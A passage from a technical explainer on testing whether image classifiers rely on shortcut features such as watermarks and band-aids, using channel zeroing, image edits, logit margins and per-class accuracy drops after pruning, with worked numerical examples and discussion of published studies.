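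For the safe, the closest equivalent would start with a copy of the photograph in which someone has painted out the watermark. A researcher would run the copy, save the maps of the twenty suspected channels, and insert them while running the original. Unlike zeros, the saved maps would keep those channels' response to any white numerals on the dial, so the result would come closer to measuring the watermark's own contribution through those channels. This assumes that the retouching is good, because the channels respond to white strokes and leftover edges from the lettering could activate them again.

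### Confidence, logits and margins

The last choice is what to record. Confidence is easy to read, but it compresses large differences when it is close to 1. The margin does not. It is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of its strongest rival. With only two classes, the confidence depends on the margin alone:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−margin))

Suppose each of five steps removes the same amount of evidence, two units of margin.

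| Steps completed | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 |

After three steps the class has lost 60 per cent of its margin, but its confidence has fallen by less than two percentage points. Although all five steps reduced the margin by the same amount, on a plot of confidence the first three would look harmless and the fifth would look critical. Someone who stopped after three steps could easily conclude that the network hardly used those channels.

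A class's confidence can fall only because a rival's logit rises, and it can stay the same when both logits fall equally. For example, if "safe" has a logit of 6 and its only rival has a logit of 4, confidence in "safe" is 0.881. If zeroing a channel lowers both logits by 3, confidence stays at 0.881 even though the logit for "safe" has halved. Recording the logits shows both kinds of change.

This affects how to read the filter-flipping results. When Achtibat and colleagues zeroed the least relevant channels first, confidence stayed high almost to the end. The predicted class's logit may still have dropped substantially, if the logits of competing classes dropped at least as much. That is plausible, because many of the 500 channels must support other classes. The curve therefore shows that the predicted class kept its lead, but gives little information about how much of the evidence for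 that class survived.

The margin can also be misleading because it uses only the strongest rival class. If all 999 other classes have logits 7 below that of "safe", the margin is 7, but confidence is only 0.52 because the many small contributions add up. Zeroing can have this effect if it slightly raises the logits of many weak classes. The strongest rival may also change during the test, so the record should include which class it was at each step.

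Recorded confidences still contain some of this information. The softmax formula divides every class by the same sum, which cancels out when one confidence is divided by another:

logit of A − logit of B = ln(confidence in A ÷ confidence in B)

If "safe" has a confidence of 0.90 and the next most likely class has 0.02, their logits differ by ln 45, or about 3.8. The four confidences that Achtibat and colleagues recorded for the safe would therefore give the differences between those four logits at every step, but not the logits themselves. When one class dominates, the smaller confidences are hard to read accurately from a plot. A confidence of 0.0005 looks the same as 0.00005, although the logit difference from the dominant class changes by 2.3.

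## Deciding whether the feature is decisive or only helpful

The network predicts the correct class as long as that class's margin stays above zero, so the recorded margins distinguish two results that look alike on a plot of falling confidence. A feature is helpful if removing it lowers the correct class's score but does not change the prediction, and decisive if removing it changes the prediction on the images tested. A decisive feature is therefore necessary for the prediction on those images, given everything else in them. A feature is sufficient if adding it to an image that lacks it makes the network predict the class.

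Suppose a network has only two classes, "safe" and "toaster", and a researcher removes the watermark from two photographs of safes.

| Photograph | Margin before | Margin after | Confidence before | Confidence after | The watermark is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | helpful |
| B | 2 | −3 | 0.88 | 0.05 | decisive |

A feature is decisive if its contribution is larger than the class's margin before removal. The watermark contributed 2 units of margin in photograph A and 5 in photograph B. A contribution of 5 would have been decisive in A as well, because removing it would have taken the margin from 4 to −1.

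The same watermark can therefore be decisive on some images and only helpful on others. Suppose it adds 3 units to the margin of each of five photographs, and those margins are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Removing it changes the first two predictions. A researcher who tested only the three most confident predictions would see none of them change.

### Why removal and insertion give different answers

Removing a feature tests whether the rest of the image is enough for the prediction, while inserting it tests whether the feature can outweigh the rest. The two results can differ even if the feature contributes the same amount in both tests.

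In a classifier for skin photographs, a band-aid might add 3 units to the margin of "mole" over "melanoma". If a photograph of a mole with a band-aid has a margin of 5, removing the band-aid lowers the margin to 2. The prediction stays "mole", so the band-aid was not necessary. If a photograph of a melanoma without a band-aid has a margin of −1, adding one raises the margin to 2. The prediction changes to "mole", so the band-aid was sufficient in that photograph. A band-aid can also be necessary without being sufficient. This happens when a network predicts "mole" only if both a band-aid and a dark spot are present, so a band-aid on bare skin won't produce the prediction.

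For skin cancer, the insertion result matters more. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) explains that in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear with only one class, melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. A classifier could therefore call a cancer benign because of a nearby band-aid. Removing band-aids from photographs of moles can't show how often that would happen, because those photographs contain no cancers.

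Achtibat and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their skin-lesion network, and the average scores moved in opposite directions, as the previous section described. They also repeated the insertion in the first layer and in an earlier middle layer, and the score for moles rose again, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of layer. They reported average scores and examples of predictions that changed in each experiment, but not the share of predictions that changed. The experiments therefore show that a band-aid can change a diagnosis, but not how often it does. The 160 images were also drawn at random from all the diagnoses. To estimate the medical risk, one would need the share of melanomas that the network relabels as moles.

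### The published cases side by side

The two ImageNet cases rest on much less data than the band-aid case.

| Case | What Achtibat and colleagues did | Images | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Zeroed 20 watermark channels in features.30 | 1 | The channels help but do not decide the prediction |
| Swimming trunks | Zeroed 20 channels found by marking bare skin, in features.28 | 1 | Confidence fell quickly |
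| Band-aid, inserted | Copied in band-aid activations | 160 | The average score for moles rose, and some predictions changed |
| Band-aid, replaced | Overwrote band-aid activations with skin | 25 | The average score for moles fell, and some predictions changed |

Achtibat and colleagues present the safe as a case of mild dependency and refer readers to their supplement for a strong one. The curves for the safe and the swimming trunks appear only as plots, and they can't be compared directly because only the safe network has batch normalisation and the layers differ. Of these layers, features.28 is the one where zeroing the twenty most relevant channels removes nearly all confidence on an average photograph. A quick fall there may therefore be no more than any twenty highly relevant channels would cause, and checking this requires a control set on the same photograph.

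Achtibat and colleagues write that the quick fall in confidence verifies the Clever Hans behaviour. The fall supports the claim that the channels help on this photograph, but confidence can fall quickly without the prediction changing. To call the channels decisive, one would have to name the class that overtook "swimming trunks" and the step at which it did so.

### From one photograph to safes in general

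Achtibat and colleagues took their experiment on the photograph of a safe to confirm that the network can use other features instead, and so works properly on images without a watermark. They did not report a test on such images. Their conclusion requires two assumptions beyond what they measured.

The twenty channels would have to carry all of the watermark's influence at that layer and none of the response to the safe itself, so that the zeroed network behaves as the intact one would on a photograph without the watermark. The other safes would also have to resemble this one. A photograph of a large steel door with a dial shows many features the network can use to recognize a safe, while one of a small grey box in a cupboard may not.

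One photograph is very weak evidence about other safes. If the network could recognise only 5 per cent of safes without the watermark, a researcher who picked one safe at random would still have a 5 per cent chance of picking one that the network recognised. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one success in one attempt is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. Fifty successes in fifty attempts would rule out any rate below about 94 per cent. These figures assume a random choice, but Achtibat and colleagues used this photograph as an illustration.

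Independent evidence supports one part of their conclusion, that the watermark helps. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added watermarks to 998 ImageNet photographs and ran the clean and marked versions through 20 pretrained networks, including VGG-16. Each watermark was a random string of seven characters in a random position. For each class, they measured how well its logit separated marked images from clean ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random marked image has a higher logit for the class than a random clean one. A class whose logit is unaffected by watermarks scores about 0.5.

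Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals. Researchers already knew that Chinese watermarks affected the class "carton", and Bykov and colleagues added others, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Their result covers many images and networks, unlike the single photograph. But it comes from an insertion test on photographs from all classes, so it shows that lettering tends to raise the logit for "safe" but not whether the rise is large enough to change predictions. If a watermark raises that logit from −2 to 1 on a photograph of a goldfish, and the goldfish logit is 12, the prediction stays "goldfish". The result also doesn't show how well the networks recognise safes that have no watermark.

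Two further tests would settle most of this. The first is to measure accuracy on safes without watermarks. Someone would have to sort the photographs carefully, since Achtibat and colleagues found that ImageNet's watermarks are sometimes hard to see. The second is to paint the watermark out of the original photograph and run the edited version through the intact network. This removes the watermark's influence from every channel in every layer, so the test doesn't depend on having found the right twenty channels. But it covers only one safe, so the first test is still needed.

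### Editing the picture

The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag shows how such an edit works. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher-vector model on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher-vector model is an older design that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Both models had high test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

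When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher-vector model's score for "horse" dropped substantially, while the neural network's barely changed. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher-vector model had classified correctly, and its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and pasting it in tests whether it is sufficient. The neural network is a control for the first test, because its score should also have dropped if cutting out the corner had damaged the pictures in general.

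The tag can't have been necessary for every horse, since four fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of the horse photographs and found four strategies in the Fisher-vector model. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. It relied on the tag in the other two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. So an average over all horse photographs would understate how much the model depended on the tag in those that had it.

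Edits can also go wrong, for example if a clumsy retouch erases part of the safe's door. Large edits can change a network's output even when they leave the suspected cue unchanged. A simple control is a placebo edit that repaints an equally large band elsewhere on the safe and leaves the watermark alone. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses similar placebos, such as replacing one background with another of the same type.

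Alavi also gives a correction for faulty edits. Suppose someone inspects a sample of the edited photographs and concludes that at most a share δ of them damaged the object. Then

share of predictions changed by valid edits ≤ share changed by all edits ÷ (1 − δ)

If 6 per cent of predictions changed and at most 10 per cent of the edits were faulty, then at most 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7 per cent, of the valid edits changed a prediction. The true share could be much lower, because some of the changes may have come from the faulty edits.

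### How far ImageNet models rely on watermarks

The class "safe" has no large test of this kind, but the class "carton" comes closest to providing one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training photographs of cartons have Chinese lettering across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, while none of the validation photographs do. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified only 48 per cent of those validation photographs correctly, compared with 76 per cent over all classes.

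Cartons may simply be hard to recognise, so the low figure alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the watermark. Li and colleagues therefore overlaid a transparent watermark on every ImageNet validation photograph. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with cartons. They tested 19 models, and the table shows the results for four of them and the average of all 19. ViT stands for vision transformer, a model that divides the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with text.

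| Model | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Change with watermark, all classes (points) | Change with watermark, cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| Average of 19 models | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 |

Of the 50 carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, ResNet-50 recognised 24 without a watermark and 44 with one. The net gain of 20 means that the watermark was decisive for at least two in five photographs, although the network recognised nearly half without it. Someone who tested only one photograph from that half could have concluded that the network worked properly without watermarks. The experiment on the safe can't rule out the same mistake.

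The column for all classes is harder to interpret. Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised the average probability it gave to "carton" by only 7.6 points, so most of the errors must have gone to other classes. The lettering covers part of the object, and it may also raise the probability of classes such as those that Bykov and colleagues identified. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are almost equally accurate on clean images, and their gains on cartons were similar, even though the watermark reduced accuracy across all classes far more for ResNet-50. The carton column is the better measure of the shortcut, because covering part of a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise.

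Later work keeps the paired design. *MiMu* (2025) tested transformers on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both, and classed the watermark as a weak shortcut. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use matching images with and without a watermark to evaluate methods that remove a feature inside the network. Their standard is that, after the removal, the network should do as well on the watermarked image as the unmodified network does on the clean one.

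That standard would also show whether the twenty safe channels were the right ones. Suppose the original photograph has a margin of 9 and the version without the watermark has a margin of 5, so the watermark contributes 4. If zeroing the channels in the original leaves a margin of 7, they account for only half of the watermark's contribution. If it leaves a margin of 1, zeroing has removed something else as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that only some of the removal methods they compared met their standard.

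### When zeroing misses a decisive feature

A feature can be decisive even though zeroing any one of its channels changes nothing. Suppose channels A and B both detect the lettering, and a later neuron adds 4 units to the margin of "safe" over "toaster" if either is active. The rest of the picture gives "toaster" a lead of 1 unit.

| Channels zeroed | Margin of "safe" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
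| None | 3 | safe |
| A | 3 | safe |
| B | 3 | safe |
| A and B | −1 | toaster |

A researcher who zeroed each channel separately would conclude that neither matters. Recording the margin instead of the prediction wouldn't help, because the margin doesn't change either. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough. Zeroing the channels together can detect this. The safe test had zeroed all twenty of its channels by the end of the run, so redundancy among them can't have hidden the watermark's effect at that point, though redundancy with the layer's other 492 channels could have.

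Whole features can also substitute for each other. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) divided a VGG-16's evidence for "basketball" into four parts, corresponding to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. They used the same convolutional layer, counted from the input, as in the safe test. If a researcher removes only the court, such a network may well keep its prediction because the outfits and faces remain, so the unchanged prediction would not show that it recognises basketballs. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the court, outfits and faces together and leave the ball.

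Alavi works out when testing one cue at a time fails. In his simplified model, each cue has a fixed strength. The network adds the strengths of the cues that point to the correct class, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the object itself has strength 3 and two shortcuts have strength 2 each. If all three point to the correct class, the total is 7. If one shortcut points to the wrong class, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the network is still right. If both do, the total is 3 − 4 = −1 and the network is wrong. Reversing only one shortcut at a time would therefore suggest that neither is dangerous. Alavi observed this failure in a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts.

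His remedy is to record how much each edit changes the logits and compare this with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant. In the example, reversing one shortcut lowers the total from 7 to 3, a change that is easy to detect even though the prediction stays the same. This works if the cues' effects are additive, but it fails for channels A and B in the table, where only the joint test detects an effect.

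Removing both shortcuts instead of reversing them would leave a total of 3 and a correct prediction. So a network can classify correctly without a shortcut and still fail when the shortcut favours the wrong class. Even a thorough removal test on safes can't rule out that a watermark makes the network mistake other objects for safes.

Later layers can also make up for part of what zeroing removes. Suppose channel A has the value 3, channel B has the value 2, and two later neurons add evidence for "safe". The first neuron outputs A. The second outputs B − A if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Before zeroing, they output 3 and 0, for a total of 3. With A set to zero, they output 0 and 2, for a total of 2. The total falls by only 1, although A supplied all 3 units before. The second neuron makes up the other 2 without any retraining, because A no longer suppresses B.

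Researchers who study language models call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid it by changing only the final representation of the image, which is followed only by a small classifier of one or two layers. Their approach therefore can't be used to study channels in the middle of a network, such as those in the safe test.

Whether compensation is misleading depends on what B detects. If B responds to the dial, the network can use the safe itself to classify the image, and it is correct to conclude that the watermark wasn't necessary. That conclusion is wrong if B responds to lettering, because B would also lose its input without the watermark. Painting out the watermark distinguishes these cases because it removes the lettering from both channels' input but leaves the dial visible.

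### When zeroing exaggerates a feature

The opposite error occurs when the zeroed channels also encode the object. Suppose "safe" has a margin of 4, and one channel contributes 5 units to it, 2 from the watermark's lettering and 3 from white numerals on the dial. Zeroing the channel lowers the margin to −1, so the watermark appears decisive. Painting out the watermark lowers the margin only to 2, so the watermark is only helpful.

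The researcher can expose the error by zeroing the same channel in the photograph that already has the watermark removed. If the channel carried only the watermark, the margin would stay at 2. But it falls to −1, and because the watermark is already gone, the numerals must account for the whole drop.

The swimming-trunks result is open to this objection. Achtibat and colleagues found the channels by marking the man's skin, but a channel that detects a bare torso may also respond to the waistband where the torso ends. If so, zeroing it would also remove some of the evidence for the trunks. A useful check would be to test the network on photographs of trunks on a hanger or a shop table, which show the garment without skin. If the network recognised most of them, bare skin could hardly be necessary for the class.

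Zeroing channels that encode the garment along with those for bare skin would make bare skin look too important. For the safe class, the more likely error is missing some of the watermark's channels, which would make the watermark look less important than it is. Each error would favour the conclusion that Achtibat and colleagues reached.

### What to report

A report of a zeroing test should first state how many images the test used, how the researcher chose them, how many contained the artifact, and how many the intact network classified correctly. Only the correctly classified images can show that a feature is necessary for a correct prediction. The main results are the share of these predictions that change after zeroing and the typical change in margin. The change in margin also reveals features that are helpful but not decisive.

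The same numbers for the controls belong next to the feature's result. The controls for zeroing channels are random sets of channels of equal size and similar activity, and the controls for edits are placebo edits. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) follow a similar rule in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* when they test whether a concept influences a class. They shift the network's internal values in the direction that represents the concept, and count the influence as significant only if it stands out from the effect of random directions. A significant result shows that the concept consistently affects the class's probability, but not that any prediction would change, so it supports calling the feature helpful but not decisive.

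The claim should then be limited to what was tested. Suppose a researcher zeroes twenty channels and tests the network on 40 images of watermarked safes that it had classified correctly. The researcher could write: "Zeroing these twenty channels of features.30 changed 3 of 40 predictions on watermarked safes (7.5 per cent; 95 per cent interval roughly 2 to 20), against an average of 1 of 40 for random sets of channels." The researcher would not claim that the network works on safes without watermarks, because all 40 images had them.

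Achtibat and colleagues zeroed twenty channels in one layer, and the prediction on one photograph of a safe did not change. They published no control curves for that photograph.

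## Measuring what other classes lose

Anyone considering pruning the watermark channels needs to know which other classes use them and how many of those classes' images the network would then misclassify. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the classes that use one of these channels, but measurements of what classes lose when channels are removed come from other networks.

### The other uses of channel 361

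An inverse search collects the images most relevant to a channel from all classes. A researcher ranks labelled photographs, and their classes, by the relevance the channel receives for each photograph's true class. CRP heatmaps of the top-ranked photographs then show which parts of each picture contributed to the class score through that channel.

Achtibat and colleagues ran this search for channel 361, one of the twenty they had zeroed. In "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", as in "safe", the heatmaps highlighted white lettering laid over the picture, so faint that the paper marks it with arrows. But in "puma" they highlighted the animal's whiskers, and in "spiderweb" the web.

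Pruning channel 361 could lower accuracy in all of these classes. Some losses would be an expected result of removing the shortcut, such as when the network recognised a whistle only because of the watermark. Others would be unintended damage, such as when the network stops recognising a puma because it no longer detects whiskers.

Achtibat and colleagues inferred from the whiskers and the web that pruning the channel "may harm" the classes that use it properly, but they did not prune it and count how many pumas the network then missed. The network might still recognize a puma by its face, ears or coat, using the layer's 511 other channels, so the loss could range from no images to a large part of the class. The search also ranks images by relevance, so its examples show where the channel matters most but not how often it matters. It covers only one of the twenty channels, and the other nineteen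 may also have legitimate uses.

### Removing one channel and testing every class

Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy each class loses when a channel is removed, though in networks without any known shortcut. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed one channel at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on 200 validation images per class. For each class they recorded the class accuracy drop, the accuracy on that class's images before removal minus the accuracy after.

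One channel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but "youth hostel" lost 23 points and "bedroom" lost 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In a second AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a channel for trade signs on a white background was most important for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". This is perhaps the channel in the study most similar to a watermark channel, because it also helped the network recognise several classes that have little in common except the printing on them.

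For more than half of the channels in the scene network's last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing any single channel changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

Overall accuracy hides such losses because it is an average. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the mean of the class accuracy drops. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes therefore lowers overall accuracy by

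23 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.06 points

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if a network went from recognising every image of one class to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 points. That is less than the standard error of the overall accuracy, which is about 0.19 points for a network that is right 76 per cent of the time on 50,000 validation images.

Some classes gained slightly when a channel was zeroed, which further hides the losses in the average. If one class loses 20 points and ten others gain 2 points each, the average doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful pattern among the classes that gained.

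Zhou and colleagues also removed several channels together. For each class, a greedy search picked the channel whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most, then repeated this with the earlier picks still removed. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random channels made a negligible difference. The comparison probably favours the greedy search somewhat, because the researchers measured accuracy on the validation set, and if the search also chose its channels there, it chose some of them partly by luck. But the gap is far too wide for luck to explain much of it.

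Removing a channel deletes one dimension from the layer's output, and deleting any dimension might hurt some class. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran another control in which they rotated the layer's output at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and reversed the rotation. For example, with only two channels, of values a and b, one rotated coordinate could be proportional to a + b. Setting it to zero subtracts the average of a and b from each channel, leaving (a − b) ÷ 2 and (b − a) ÷ 2, without removing either channel. In a layer with hundreds of channels, a random coordinate mixes a little of each.

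In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing real channels hurt the worst-hit class more than removing these random mixtures did. So the damage depends on the information in particular channels. The difference in overall accuracy was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified it 1,000 times in their plots to make it visible.

Unlike AlexNet, the safe network has batch normalisation. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, single channels carried less information specific to one class, and removing one did less damage to the worst-hit class. Pruning channel 361 alone should therefore do less damage to "puma" than removing the waterfall channel did to "waterfall". This expectation does not extend to pruning all twenty channels.

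What a channel responds to only partly predicts which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the channels of three trained networks and tested it on two others. Using each channel's selectivity for every class, it named the right class 38 per cent of the time. Two other descriptions of the channels did about as well, and combining all three gave 39 per cent. This is impressive with 365 classes to choose from, but the prediction was still wrong for about six channels in ten. They did not test relevance as a predictor, which might do better. Until someone does, the results of an inverse search are best treated as candidates to check by measurement.

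### Removing twenty channels, or all but twenty

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of channels as large as the one in the safe test. They zeroed channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene and did not retrain the network. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 channels by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on training images. They then measured the effect of removing whole sets on held-out images, so that removing a channel ranked high by luck would not also appear to reduce accuracy in the final result.

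They measure class accuracy with a two-way test of whether an image belongs to the class or to any other. The two sides are weighted equally, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For "ski resort", the four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
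| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing only the top four channels lowered the two-way accuracy to 64.0 per cent. The pattern held for the other classes. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's twenty most important channels lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

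Bau and colleagues say that removing the twenty ski-resort channels hardly affects accuracy over all classes. That is a fair description of the average, which fell by 0.7 points, but over 365 classes this drop adds up to about 256 points. "Ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them, so the other classes must have lost well over 100 points between them, even allowing for rounding. The published figures do not show whether many classes lost a fraction of a point or a few lost a great deal, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to prune a shortcut.

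The last row of the table shows the risk of testing only one class. With 492 channels removed, the network still separates ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before, but it is nearly useless for everything else. Similarly, a flat confidence curve for "safe" would not show how well the network still recognizes pumas.

Bau and colleagues also found that the channels whose meaning people can name most easily tend to be important to many classes, while channels that matter to one class or none match human concepts less well. A researcher looking for a shortcut will naturally choose channels with a clear meaning, such as those that respond to written characters. If this pattern extends to ImageNet networks, removing these channels is likely to affect the most classes.

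### Whether class-selective channels matter

Zhou and colleagues were replying to *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, in which Morcos and colleagues judged a channel's importance by how much zeroing it changed the network's loss, a measure of error, over the whole test set. The correlation between class selectivity and importance was only 0.095 in a small network that reads handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where more selective channels tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective channels might even harm a network, and that studying them one by one could mislead researchers about how networks work.

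Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy, but they found that selectivity did predict large drops in accuracy on single classes. A hypothetical example of a network with 365 classes shows how both findings can be true.

| Channel | Damage when removed | Overall drop (points) | Largest class drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | One class loses 50 points | 0.14 | 50 |
| General | Every class loses 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |

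Zeroing the general channel lowers average accuracy more, but zeroing the specialised one causes a far larger drop in the worst-affected class. If selective channels behave like the specialised one, zeroing them will reduce overall accuracy only slightly while greatly reducing accuracy on one class.

This explanation works best when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so a loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to notice. The negative correlation there must have another source, and Morcos and colleagues traced most of it to the early layers. Early channels tend to be unselective, and removing them did more damage in the study's networks than removing later ones. Within the later layers, they found no relationship between selectivity and importance.

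The dispute has limited bearing on channel 361, because both groups measured selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to channels that are selective for features. Channel 361 responds to white strokes in whistles, safes, pumas and spider webs, so it is selective for a feature and probably not very selective for any one class. We can't predict from its low class selectivity or its clear meaning how much removing it would reduce accuracy. The dispute is still relevant to the choice of measure, because we can only learn how removal affects pumas by measuring accuracy on puma images.

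Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to the method both sides had used. Removing a channel from a trained network shows the effect of losing something the rest of the network learned to work with, but it can't show whether the network had to learn such a channel.

Their alternative was to change what networks learn. They added a term to the training loss,

loss = classification error − α · (average class selectivity of the channels)

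so that a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without any effect on test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of 2 points. In a ResNet18 on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. Networks evidently can classify well without highly class-selective channels.

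That is strong evidence about what networks need to learn, but pruning raises a narrower question. Someone who prunes channel 361 has one finished network that already relies on the channel, and pruning removes the channel without retraining. The objection about missing learning therefore applies only if the network will be retrained afterwards, in which case the researcher should measure the losses after retraining. Because channels can be redundant, the test should simultaneously zero all the channels that would be pruned.

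### Uneven damage from pruning whole networks

Engineers usually prune networks to make them smaller, and they remove individual weights more often than whole channels. This pruning also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, fitted a regression to the class accuracies of many pruned models. Classes with few training images and classes with complex images had lower accuracy, even after the regression controlled for how much of the network was removed and each class's accuracy before pruning.

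Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked which classes lose more than their share of accuracy when a model is pruned. They trained populations of pruned and unpruned models and subtracted each model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. They then compared the two populations with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different means without assuming equal spread. If overall accuracy falls from 76% to 70% and a class falls from 80% to 74%, the class stays 4 points above overall accuracy, so the test shows no difference. If the class instead falls from 80% to 60%, it goes from 4 points above overall accuracy to 10 points below.

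This design shows whether a pruning method tends to harm a class across many trained models. An audit of channel 361 concerns one model, and channel 361 would be a different channel in another training run, so the researcher has to compare the same network's predictions on each image before and after pruning. The subtraction is also less suitable here, because a 6-point drop in every class after pruning a watermark channel is a serious loss even though no class loses more than the others.

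Uneven losses across classes sometimes come from the pruning method rather than from what the network has lost. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) examined networks that sort internet traffic into 34 types, mostly kinds of attack. Removing 80 per cent of the weights in every layer lowered overall accuracy by 16 points and materially damaged 17 of the 34 classes. Most of this damage came from pruning the first layer, which had only 192 weights. Leaving those weights alone prevented nearly all of it. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics after pruning also undid much of the damage, without changing any weights.

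Traffic records differ from photographs, and removing 80 per cent of a network's weights is much more drastic than removing twenty channels. But batch normalisation can also create artificial damage in the safe network if zeroing a channel before normalisation leaves it at a positive constant. A researcher should rule that out before concluding that the network needs the channel to recognise pumas.

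Biswas also set a rule in advance for what counts as damage. A class's recall, the share of its records that the model labels correctly, had to fall by at least 10 points and by more than twice the normal variation between training runs. Both conditions had to hold in at least three of five independently trained models. Without such a rule, it's easy to find damaged classes in almost any table of class accuracies.

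### Separating real drops from noise

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image accounts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy. Suppose that removing a channel changes the outcome for exactly five images in every class, and that each of the five is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The expected change in each class's accuracy is then zero. But all five go from right to wrong with probability 1 in 32, so about 31 of the 1,000 classes will drop 10 points by chance. A researcher who ranks the classes by lost accuracy will find these at the top, where they will appear to have been harmed by the removal.

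Zhang (2026) measured this noise in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, after pruning individual weights from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang split the 50 images of each class into halves, computed the drop in each half, and correlated the two sets of drops across classes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the halves agreed perfectly, and 0 that the differences between classes were pure noise. The correlation was 0.70 with 90 per cent of the weights removed, but only 0.49 with 70 per cent removed, because the true differences between classes were smaller while the noise remained.

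Retraining alone also changes class accuracies. Zhang retrained one copy of the network without pruning it, and class accuracies shifted with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Retraining with 70 per cent of the weights pruned gave a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Anyone who compared only the pruned, retrained network with the original would have blamed pruning for changes that retraining causes by itself. Plain zeroing avoids this problem because it involves no retraining, but any correction that retrains the network needs a control copy retrained without the correction.

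McNemar's test is the standard choice for comparing a single network before and after the removal. It uses only the images whose outcome changes. For a given class, let b be the number of images that the network gets right before the removal and wrong after it, and g the number that it gets wrong before and right after. The class accuracy drop is (b − g) ÷ 50. If the removal does no harm to the class in general, each changed image is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of at least b losses among the b + g changed images is then the probability of at least b heads in b + g coin tosses.

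Suppose "puma" loses 12 images and gains 1, a drop of 22 points. Thirteen coin tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible outcomes, and 14 of them contain at least 12 heads, so the probability is 14 ÷ 8,192, or 0.0017. For a class chosen in advance, this would be convincing evidence of harm.

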